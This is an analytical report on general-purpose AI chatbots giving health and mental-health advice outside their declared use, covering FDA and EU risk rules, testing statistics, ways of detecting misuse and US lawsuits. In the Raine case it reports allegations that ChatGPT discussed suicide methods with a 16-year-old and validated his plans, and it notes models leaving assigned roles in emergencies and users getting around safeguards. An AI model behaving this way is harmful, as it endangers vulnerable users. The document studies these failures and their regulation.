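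However, another language model wrote this test's messages, which were typically more than 500 words long and included every relevant fact. A 15-year-old in distress may type six words. In 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues came closer to that situation by posing as teenagers in crisis, and found that general assistants responded appropriately much more often than companion apps. This is mildly reassuring about the boy in case C, who uses a general assistant, at least for a crisis he states openly.

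Chatbots' scores on handling emergencies don't show whether their ordinary advice helps young people. A *JAMA Network Open* study of adolescents and young adults, summarised by the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, noted that no standard benchmark exists for mental health advice from AI. Black respondents in the study found such advice less helpful than other respondents did.

Researchers have less evidence on older people, although medical advice, good or bad, can affect them more. They often take several medicines at once, and some have heart attacks without chest pain. Bean's groups resembled the British adult population demographically, but the researchers recruited them through an online platform, so an 85-year-old who struggles with a keyboard is unlikely to have taken part.

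Researchers have also paid little attention to language. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on 30 Japanese descriptions of invented patients' symptoms. It reports that the model kept under-rating warning signs even after the researchers changed its settings to make its answers more repeatable. Because all the prompts were in Japanese, the audit cannot show whether the model would have done better in English. Models have a great deal of Japanese text to learn from, so the result may not carry over to languages with less, such as Hausa or Quechua. Research on older tools is also limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, all from high-income countries and all of software that followed fixed rules.

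### The November 2025 advisory committee

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorised. The chair limited the meeting to products with a declared medical purpose, so the advice does not directly cover general-purpose chatbots.

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical device that talks like a therapist, then extended the device's stated use step by step. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the device in detail, and FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) gives a fuller account of the committee's reaction.

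| Version of the device | Intended users | The committee's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| On prescription | Adults aged 22 or over with major depression who are not in therapy | Could widen access, but needs strong trials and close monitoring |
| Over the counter | People who already have a diagnosis | Conceivable only for mild depression, with a way to verify the diagnosis |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | People with symptoms but no diagnosis | Much riskier, because AI could not yet reliably judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts |
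| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | People who feel sad and have not seen a clinician | The highest risk of all |

Differences in disease rates support this ranking. Everyone who receives the prescription version has a diagnosis. Many people who buy the diagnostic version would be sad because of a bereavement or a thyroid problem rather than depression, so more of its depression diagnoses would be wrong, even with the same software.

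The FDA then asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger, which is how it defines children and adolescents for devices. Members wanted large paediatric trials, advice from child psychiatrists, continuous oversight by a clinician, and different designs for different stages of development. They had "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter or autonomous use by this group. The boy in case C already uses a product in a similar way, although its maker doesn't call it therapy.

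Members also worried that a device's use would drift beyond what its maker had evidence for. They suggested letting the prescribing clinician see how the patient uses it, and having the device remind patients of its purpose and limits. Reminders may have little effect. One speaker told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts, and a member, Tom Maddox, argued that regulators may have to limit what such systems can do. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Her objection applies to the device's intended user, since the FDA's hypothetical patient had repeatedly refused therapy.

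### When untested use may still be better than the alternative

Most of these studies compare AI's answers with the correct ones. Someone deciding whether to use AI would more usefully compare it with what she would do otherwise, which may be to do nothing.

Participants in Bean's study who used chatbots did no better than the control group, but the control group had a good alternative. Most of them used a search engine or trusted websites, especially the National Health Service's. People without a free, reliable source in their own language might have gained more from chatbots. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which a specialised symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care.

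The committee heard similar evidence about mental health. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, said digital tools help most when people are receiving no other care. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented Therabot, a generative chatbot his team built for therapy. In a randomised trial, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved markedly.

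The Therabot trial is good evidence that such a chatbot can help, but weaker evidence for letting people use one unsupervised. Staff reviewed every message and stepped in when necessary, and the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which the committee considered too easy a comparison. Therabot also learned from material that experts had written for it, so the results don't carry over to a general-purpose assistant that a teenager confides in.

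Banning the use of AI products on untested groups can also harm those groups. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that children should not use autonomous AI therapy until companies had proved it safe and effective in adults. This is sensible for a product that could make a suicidal child worse, but if regulators applied the same order to every AI device, children would wait years for tools that adults already had. Zapotoczny and colleagues note that paediatric devices already lag behind adult ones by as much as a decade. Paediatricians have long prescribed adult drugs off-label because their patients could not wait that long. Several committee members also noted that some teenagers cannot see a therapist because of stigma or because their parents object.

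The argument that an AI product is better than nothing can also become an excuse for not providing better care. The committee feared that poorer children would get chatbots while others got clinicians. The argument is strongest where the shortage is real, the software's mistakes are easy to catch, and somebody records the results. A rural hospital with no children's radiologist could reasonably run adult fracture software on a ten-year-old's X-ray if a doctor also reads the image and the hospital records the errors. Sending the child home based on the software's result alone would be much harder to justify.

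## Whether foreseeable misuse can be analysed for a general-purpose model

To judge whether an untested use is worth its risk, someone has to think of the use and estimate the harm it could do. For decades, medical device makers have had a procedure for this, which works well when a product does one job. A chatbot maker can apply the same procedure to almost any misuse that someone identifies, but nobody can list every possible misuse.

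### The routine for a narrow device

*Medical devices* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization usually called ISO 14971, sets out a routine for analysing risk. It divides risk into the probability of a harm and its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a hazard. For example, a wrong dose on a screen is a hazard, and the situation becomes hazardous when a nurse with a syringe in her hand reads it.

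The maker must consider misuse that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", whether deliberate or not, by professionals or laypeople. Johner Institute, a consultancy, contrasts this with "abnormal use", such as sabotage, gross negligence or a hospital technician disabling the alarms on a ventilator. The two categories can overlap, because a maker can readily predict that staff will silence alarms that go off falsely every ten minutes.

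*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, by Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, illustrates the routine with software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The table applies each step to a tool of that kind, with invented details.

| Step | What the maker of the X-ray software does |
|---|---|
| State the intended use | Helps GPs decide whom to refer, among patients aged 40 to 85 with symptoms |
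| List foreseeable misuse | A GP runs it on a 30-year-old, or takes a clear result to rule out pneumonia |
| Identify hazards and hazardous situations | The software misses a tumour, and the GP relies on the clear result |
| Estimate probability and severity | 10 late diagnoses per 10,000 X-rays, some of them fatal |
| Control the risk | A radiologist also reads every clear image, and the software rejects patients under 40 |
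| Judge what remains | 2 late diagnoses per 10,000 X-rays, against the benefit of earlier referrals |
| Learn from use | Compare clear results with later diagnoses, and look for new kinds of misuse |

The estimates come from arithmetic. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 patients have cancer and the software misses 20 of them. If GPs refer ten of those 20 anyway because they have symptoms, the other ten get a late diagnosis. If the radiologist catches eight of those ten, two late diagnoses remain. The maker must then check whether the control creates a new risk. A radiologist who sees thousands of correctly cleared images may stop looking closely.

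ISO requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable. Two careful companies could therefore reach different decisions about the same two patients. The analysis is still manageable because the software accepts only one kind of image and gives only one kind of answer.

### The same steps for case C

Makers of products other than medical devices can also use the standard's process, so the assistant's maker could apply it to the case of the 15-year-old with depression. The assistant is intended to help adults with writing and research, so a teenager confiding in it is misuse, and that misuse is foreseeable given the surveys of young people's chatbot use.

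The hazards are easy to list. The assistant might miss a hint of suicidal intent, agree with the boy that he is worthless, describe a method, or refuse so abruptly that he stops confiding in anyone. The hazardous situation is that he is alone at night and confides only in the assistant.

Estimating the probability of harm is harder. Suppose 100,000 under-age users mention suicidal thoughts in a month and the assistant responds badly to 2 per cent of them, or 2,000. The company could estimate the number of users from its conversations and the rate of bad responses by having clinicians mark test answers. It would still not know how many of the 2,000 teenagers were harmed by the response, since its records end when a user closes the app. The X-ray company can look up later diagnoses, but the chatbot company would need to follow teenagers over time and compare them with similar teenagers who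 confided in nobody.

The company can still act on severity, because the worst outcome is death. It could train the model to recognise a crisis, estimate users' ages and show a helpline. The company should also analyse the risks of each control. A strict age check will lock out some adults and may send the boy to a companion app, and these apps responded worse than general assistants to simulated teenage crises. An alert to his parents could help him or put him in danger at home.

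Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is awkward for a company that has excluded the use, because it can hardly justify risk to teenagers by citing the comfort other teenagers get from a product they are not supposed to have. Gradual harm is also hard to assess this way, since a severity scale built around injuries has no obvious place for a year of growing loneliness.

The exercise is still worth doing, and a company could start on it right away. But it began with a case that somebody had already described, and it is much less help in deciding how many other cases the company should describe.

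### What Article 9 requires

European law will make a version of this routine compulsory for high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks from the intended purpose, estimate the risks from both that purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any risks that monitoring reveals after sale. It must then reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.

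The wording does not clearly require providers to act on the risks of misuse. Paragraph 2(d) requires measures for the risks in point (a), which covers only the intended purpose. Misuse appears in point (b), which concerns estimation. On a literal reading, the provider of a hiring tool built for English CVs would have to estimate the harm if recruiters used it on Polish ones, but could then leave the tool unchanged. Paragraph 5 supports a wider reading because it requires providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include those from misuse. A court would probably prefer this reading, since evaluating a risk serves little purpose if the provider can then ignore it.

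Three other limits matter for general-purpose products:

- The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider might argue that a failure nobody knows how to fix falls outside it, although the provider could usually still warn people.
- Providers must test against "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance, but the article gives no numbers. The thresholds must suit the intended purpose, and nothing expressly requires a test of misuse.
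- Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 "in view of its intended purpose". A company that declares its assistant adults-only could argue that this excludes the boy in case C.

Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, interprets the draft Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight. Those requirements would remove some risks, and providers would have to find and reduce the rest under Article 9. The article gives few specifics for such a demanding task. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), may supply some. They call for Commission guidelines by August 2027 on combining Article 9 with the risk management that product laws already require. They also let the Commission limit Article 9 where a product law protects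 people at least as well, so a medical device maker may mainly follow device law.

### Thirty million tests

A provider that wants a threshold for Article 9 could start with basic statistics. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

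*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*

For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, *n* is about 3,000. A single failure along the way raises the number to about 4,700.

That is feasible for one use. But an assistant with 50 important uses, 20 kinds of user and ten languages would have 10,000 combinations, and testing each one separately would take 30 million tests in total. If a clinician needed two minutes to mark each answer, marking them all would take a million hours.

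A model that passed could still fail many times. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 40,000 failures a day if each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every day asked one question. Most failures would harm nobody, but the company could not tell in advance which ones would cause harm.

The figure of 30 million depends on treating every combination as a separate product that must meet the same standard. Relaxing that assumption changes the total a great deal:

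| What the tester wants to show | Tests needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence for each | 30 million | If all 10,000 failed at exactly 0.1%, about 500 would still pass by luck |
| All combinations are below 0.1%, with 95% confidence in the whole set | About 122 million | The tests may not resemble real use |
| Each use, each kind of user and each language is below 0.1% on average | 150,000 | Failures that appear only in certain combinations |
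| The 100 riskiest combinations are below 0.1% | 300,000 | The other 9,900, and mistakes in the ranking |
| The average over all conversations is below 0.1% | 3,000 | Almost anything rare |

The third row needs far fewer tests because one test can count towards three categories. A question about a baby's fever in Hausa is evidence about how the model handles fever questions, questions from parents and Hausa. Counting a test this way is reasonable if a model that handles fevers well and Hausa well also handles fevers in Hausa. That assumption may fail for language and age in particular, so a careful tester would check some combinations directly.

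The last row shows how misleading pooling can be. A combination that makes up one conversation in 10,000 could fail every time and add only 0.01 percentage points to the average failure rate. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has about a three-in-four chance of missing it.

Ranking combinations by risk seems the better way to reduce testing. A tester can accept a higher error rate for rhymes in a poem than for a newborn's drug dose, and a threshold of 1 per cent takes only 300 tests. The two axes the FDA has outlined, a product's independence and the harm from a wrong output, would give testers a reasonable first ranking, but only of the combinations they had already thought of.

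These totals also assume that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations, that markers recognise failures, and that the model stays the same. None of these assumptions is safe. Rewording one question 3,000 times gives much less information than asking 3,000 different questions. An AI marker would save the million hours, but if it missed half the failures, the tester would need twice as many tests, and if it shared the model's blind spot, no number of tests would be enough. In long conversations, a mistake in the fifth message can affect the fiftieth. The tester must also restart the count for each new version of the model, unless they can show that little has changed.

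The same problem is partly why the FDA is considering general benchmarks and more monitoring after sale. The agency has little experience to draw on. According to MedTech Dive, it has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that use generative AI.

### Does "foreseeable" still limit anything?

For an ordinary product, the word "foreseeable" limits which misuses the maker must analyse. A ladder company has to consider people standing on the top rung, but not people using the ladder as a stretcher. The word seems to set no such limit for a general assistant. Users can type whatever they like, so anyone can predict that some will ask about doses, divorces, explosives and what a dead parent would have said. If every kind of use is foreseeable, a duty to analyse foreseeable misuse becomes a duty to analyse everything. No company could comply with that duty, so a regulator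 could accuse any company it chose of breaching it.

This argument is right about kinds of use but hardly covers particular failures, which are often hard to foresee. Anyone could have predicted that suicidal people would write to ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding normal blood results to a message made the crisis banner disappear, which hardly anyone would have predicted. Even a perfect list of uses would not have included that fault. The term "foreseeable" is therefore too broad when applied to uses, and it does little to help identify failures.

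The usual reply is that foreseeing a use only puts it on the list, and that likelihood and severity then decide how much work it deserves. A chatbot company can do better here than most manufacturers, because it can count what its customers do. Suppose it handles a billion messages a day:

| Request | Messages a day | Seriously wrong answers, if 1 in 100 | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
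| Song lyrics | 10 million | 100,000 | Embarrassment |
| A child's medicine dose | 100,000 | 1,000 | Death |
| Whether a wild mushroom is edible | 1,000 | 10 | Death |

The reply succeeds to the extent that the company can safely leave lyrics until last, although they produce by far the most errors. But messages about mushrooms stay near the top of the list, even though they are only one in a million. At this scale even an extremely unusual use can happen every day, so low likelihood rules out fewer uses than it would for a ladder.

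Usage data also arrive late. They show what people did with the last version, so there are none yet for a new ability, such as placing orders or reading medical scans. The data may not cover a toy or clinic app that another firm has built on the model.

Even with good data, the ranking doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. ISO leaves that level to the maker, and Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges. Barrett and colleagues suggest a partial solution in their guidance on high-consequence AI risks. Where nobody can measure a probability, they want developers at least to look for misuse through a process that an outsider can check. A company could then show that it had searched properly, though not that it had found everything. It seems realistic for a regulator to require companies to show this.

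The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent is more precise. It starts from a forbidden output, so nobody has to list the uses that might lead to it. The output must be reproducible as well as foreseeable for the ban to apply, and testers can check reproducibility by trying to produce it. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also take account of foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

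Analysing foreseeable misuse works when legislators can describe the bad output clearly. They could probably describe a reply that recommends ten times the correct dose for a child. A reply that leaves a depressed teenager slightly more alone is much harder to describe, because it may be perfectly kind.

### Working backward from what the model can do

Onitiu and colleagues think that the usual risk-management process for medical devices is hard to apply to a language model, even one with a declared medical purpose. In this process, which they call "forward-walking", the maker fixes the intended use and then estimates, controls and monitors the risks that follow from it. They imagine lung-cancer software, built on a medical language model, that lets a GP upload an X-ray with the patient's notes and type a question. They argue that the process fails at three points for this software.

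The intended use shifts with the question. One GP asks for a report on suspected lung cancer, and another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers both, so a tool for one disease comes to be used for any lung disease. The GP's suspicion also shapes the question, so if she leaves something out of the notes, the model's answer is based on incomplete information.

The risks are also hard to control. Suppose reviewers find that the model invents symptoms of pneumonia and then wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. The maker cannot say how often this will happen, so it has to rank the error by severity alone. The whole product looks unacceptable if the maker assumes the worst, but assuming mild harm means accepting errors it cannot predict. Training on human feedback can discourage plain falsehoods, but the invented symptoms are real signs of pneumonia,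 though this patient does not have them. Training on more examples of empyema makes the model better at a task outside its purpose and does little to stop it inventing symptoms.

Monitoring becomes difficult because the model may produce output about diseases and patient groups for which the maker never validated it. It is also hard to say when one of these models has malfunctioned, because they sometimes make up information as a by-product of working normally.

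The point about controls is the strongest of the three. The point about shifting use is weaker, because EU device law defines a product's intended purpose by the maker's statements. A GP who asks about an abscess is using the product off-label, and the maker could prevent that by replacing the text box with a few fixed questions. The point about monitoring rests partly on a confusion between two kinds of change. A model adapts its answers to the current conversation, but what it learned in training usually stays fixed until the maker updates it, so the maker knows when to test again.

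Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers also work backward. A maker would begin with what the model can do within one language task, such as answering questions about X-rays, and ask which intended uses could follow. It would then work through three matters before settling its declaration:

- which questions the model can handle, how users should phrase them, and which clinical need the answers meet;
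- which errors its controls reduce, which ones remain, and for which tasks the remainder is tolerable;
- which faults, such as invented facts, will persist at scale and need monitoring in real time, perhaps with a separate system that checks the answers.

This is sensible advice for a firm building a medical tool. The firm should test its tool on the abscess question before writing the label, then either include that use in the label or block it. The evidence for the proposal is thin, though, because the paper applies it only to a hypothetical product. Onitiu and colleagues also acknowledge that a device maker would need information from the developer of the underlying model, which it may not have.

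The remedy helps less with a general assistant because it depends on starting from one bounded task, and the range of things ChatGPT can do is not bounded. A company that worked backward from everything its assistant can do would soon have to analyse the 10,000 combinations again.

### How wide can a declared purpose be?

The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, runs the AI Airlock, a programme for working through regulatory problems with real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports a discussion on 5 February 2026 of a related question, how makers of language-model products should define and validate an intended purpose. The participants came from companies, the health service, universities and patient groups, among others, and their views are not MHRA policy.

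The participants set no limit on how broad a product's stated purpose can be, but they used two examples to identify points at which a product goes beyond it. TORTUS listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. Its makers have registered it in the lowest-risk device class, but it is hard to say when a note-taker starts to support diagnosis. Numan sells a health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and plans to have it explain customers' blood tests. The participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted a person's own results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

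They also thought wording mattered, since "You have this disease" sounded to them like a medical function and "You may have this disease" did not. That distinction seems too generous, because a frightened person may act on either sentence and a company could easily add "may" to every answer. The approach in the FDA's discussion paper, which is to judge an answer by its substance, is better.

The participants' remarks on risk support the arithmetic above. An error rate that is low before sale can still endanger many patients once a product is widely used, and an average error rate doesn't distinguish a mistake about an allergy from a mistake about the weather. They also described a "reliance bias paradox" in TORTUS. The more accurate its notes are, the less carefully clinicians check them, so this checking may work less well in use than it did in testing.

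The participants considered disclaimers insufficient and wanted technical guardrails against both foreseeable and unforeseeable use. One of their examples was a product that answers only a predefined set of questions, which also blocks misuse that nobody has thought of. The MHRA report does not say so, but the discussion suggests that a purpose is too wide to validate if the maker cannot show that the product stays within it.

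The participants recognised that patients who find a regulated product too restrictive can ask a general chatbot instead, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would help the makers of regulated products, some of whom were participants, but people with no alternative to a general chatbot would be worse off.

### Ways of finding misuse

Many developers don't even list intended uses. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 32,000 model cards in which developers had completed the sections on intended uses and on risks in only 17 to 23 per cent of cases. Several methods can help, and they find different things.

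#### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. PIRG's tests of the toy bear Kumma came close to this. They found a fault that the toy's maker had missed, but they didn't show how often children encountered it. Testers can also only try what they think of, and a team of healthy adults may not write the way a depressed teenager does. Developers can have another model write thousands of attacks. But in a study by Bean and colleagues, patients simulated by a language model were poor predictors of where real people would go wrong.

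#### Lists of uses written by a model

A language model can also propose uses that its developers haven't considered. Herdel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life and to say what each was for, who would operate it and whom it would affect. GPT-4 then discarded unrealistic uses and sorted the rest by risk level under the AI Act. The list covered 96 per cent of the uses the researchers found in published studies. About 12 per cent of its entries appeared to be missing from the research literature, including checking the identities of asylum seekers and spotting illegal loggers. Compliance experts agreed with 94.5 per cent of the risk labels.

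These are good results for a few hours of computing, but facial recognition is an easy case because it is one ability applied in different places, while a general assistant has thousands of abilities. The comparison was also with published research, much of which was probably in GPT-4's training data, rather than with what people actually do. Herdel and colleagues say they did not aim for an exhaustive list. RiskRAG, a later tool from some of the same researchers, drafts risk reports from existing model cards and real incidents, which ties its suggestions more closely to experience. Neither tool estimates how common a use will be.

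#### Analysis of real conversations

Companies can measure how people use a general-purpose model from their own records. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a language model summarises conversations, removes identifying details and groups similar ones, so staff see the groups and not the chats. On artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy. It also exposed a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation looked suspicious.

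Clio protects privacy partly by hiding groups that are too small, so it is weakest on rare uses, including some of the most dangerous. A company also cannot see a user's age unless the user reveals it.

#### Incident reports

Incident reports describe actual harm, so they can reveal failures that no tester imagined. They rarely show how many people used the product safely, and they depend on somebody connecting the harm with the product. Participants at the MHRA's workshop doubted that laypeople would notice a product drifting outside its purpose, and suggested that clinicians act as "smoke detectors". They also wanted a channel for reporting use outside a product's purpose, like the ones security researchers use for software flaws. Such a channel would catch some misuse before anyone was hurt.

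A planned trial in real use can supply the missing totals. MedTech Dive reports that companies in an FDA pilot called TEMPO collect data from patients without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

#### Technical limits on scope

A company that cannot foresee every misuse can reduce the number of possible ones. A list of forbidden requests stops only the misuse that somebody predicted, while a list of permitted requests also stops misuse that nobody predicted. The insulin app UpDoc takes the second approach and locks when a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover. Such limits have to be part of the software. When Weissman and colleagues only instructed general models to stay within a role, the models often left it in emergencies. An assistant that answered only permitted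 questions would no longer be general, so this method suits the toy in case B much better than the product the boy in case C uses.

| Method | What it can foresee | What it cannot foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Serious failures that testers think of trying, before release | How often they will occur, and failures that only unfamiliar users provoke |
| Model-written lists | Kinds of use and affected groups that developers overlooked | Which uses will become common, and how the product will fail in them |
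| Conversation analysis | Growth in a use that is already under way | Uses of abilities not yet released, very rare uses, and harm after the chat ends |
| Incident reports | Repeats of a harm that someone has noticed and reported | The first case, and slow harm that nobody traces to the product |
| Limits on scope | Nothing, but a list of permitted uses blocks many unforeseen ones | Errors within the permitted uses, and people switching to a less restricted product |

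## Who is liable when an undeclared use causes harm

No method of detecting misuse finds all of it, so some undeclared uses will hurt people, and courts will have to decide who pays. This is separate from the work of regulators such as the FDA or a European authority, which decide before an accident which legal duties apply to a product, often based on its intended use. A court decides afterwards whether somebody sold an unsafe product or behaved carelessly. A company can therefore be right that its chatbot is not a medical device and still lose a lawsuit over its medical advice.

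### The American rules

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the company was careless.

In most states a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. California, where most of the chatbot cases are pending, gives injured people two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks a warning about a danger that the maker knew or could have known about.

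Courts stopped limiting manufacturers' duties to the intended use decades ago. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver was hurt when a head-on crash pushed the steering column into his head. General Motors argued that nobody intends cars to collide. A federal appeals court ruled that collisions are inevitable in driving, so a carmaker should design for them. Misuse remains a narrow defence. California's standard jury instructions require misuse "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

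| How the person used the product | Effect on a product claim in California |
|---|---|
| As the maker intended | No misuse defence |
| Against the instructions, but foreseeably | The claim survives, though the jury may reduce the damages |
| In an extraordinary way that was the sole cause of the harm | The claim fails |

The reduction in the middle row is called comparative fault. If a jury sets the damages at $2 million and finds the user 25 per cent to blame, the company pays $1.5 million. Many other states reject the claim altogether if the user is at least half to blame. Juries generally compare a teenager's conduct with that of a reasonable person of the same age, so a 15-year-old is less likely to lose much of his claim than an adult who did the same thing.

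Judges have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They have made exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to look after the person or when its conduct caused an uncontrollable suicidal impulse. A family suing a chatbot company over a suicide may have to show that an exception applies or persuade the court to depart from the rule.

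#### Doctors and the learned intermediary rule

Doctors and hospitals mainly sell services, so patients usually sue them for malpractice. The patient must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' malpractice and may also be liable for its own decisions, such as adopting a tool without checking it.

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device satisfies its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who decides what to tell them. In case A, the assistant's maker might argue that the paediatrician was such an intermediary. But judges developed the rule for prescription products, and it protects only a maker that gave an adequate warning. If the company knows that the model tends to get babies' doses wrong, it doesn't warn the doctor of that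 by banning medical advice in its terms of service. The maker couldn't use this argument in case C, which involves no doctor.

Makers of medical devices with full premarket approval have much stronger protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design and warnings. A clearance like the one for UpDoc, an insulin app, generally doesn't have that effect, and a company can't use this defense for a chatbot that has never been through FDA review.

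### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have been reluctant to call words a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot resembles the book when people use it for general information about mushrooms, but it resembles a chart when they use it to determine from a photograph that a particular mushroom is safe to eat.

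The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), she dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

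Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is much harder to apply to a model that flatters unhappy people than to an age check, because the model's design fault is a tendency to produce certain words. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

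The ruling also matters to companies that support an app's developer. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, says she sufficiently alleged that Google significantly helped Character.AI's operations and knew of the product's dangers. That part of the ruling may also be relevant to an AI company that helps a toy firm with a talking bear.

*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that the parties have agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a verdict. No appeals court has reviewed the Florida trial judge's decision, and it doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI takes the opposite position. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the company has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service. If OpenAI wins that argument, it escapes strict liability, but the families can still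 try to prove negligence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The case has not yet gone to trial.

The parents allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, and that it eventually discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their *Complaint* makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over its lack of warnings, and two allege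 negligence on the same grounds. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets the family pursue claims Adam could have brought himself.

#### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reproduces the passage and describes two parts of the terms of use that OpenAI relied on. One prohibits asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. The other limits OpenAI's liability and has users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that the terms required parental consent for users under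 18 and forbade bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT exactly as the company had programmed it to behave. The family had already alleged, in an amended complaint that October, that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm before Adam died.

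#### What the terms of use can prove

In its answer, OpenAI uses its terms in two ways. The first, and weaker, is as a contract that limits what the company owes. California courts have long refused to let manufacturers use contract terms to escape strict liability for injuries, and state law lets minors cancel most contracts.

OpenAI can also use its terms of use as evidence that Adam's use was unintended. They are good evidence of that, but OpenAI's answer lists together several kinds of use that the law distinguishes. Under the rule in *Larsen*, a use that is unintended, unauthorised and improper may still be one that the maker should have designed for. Only an unforeseeable use gives OpenAI a complete defence, and the terms weaken that defence, because a company that forbids requests for advice about self-harm has foreseen that people will make them. If OpenAI's system flagged Adam's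 messages, as the family alleges, the company could have known about his use while it was happening.

OpenAI's better argument is that it foresaw distressed users and trained ChatGPT to direct them to help, but could not foresee that a user would work around those safeguards. This may persuade a jury that the design was reasonable or that Adam shared some of the fault. It is less likely to defeat the claim outright, because users have worked around chatbots' safeguards since chatbots appeared, and courts usually ask whether a maker could foresee the general kind of misuse, not its exact course.

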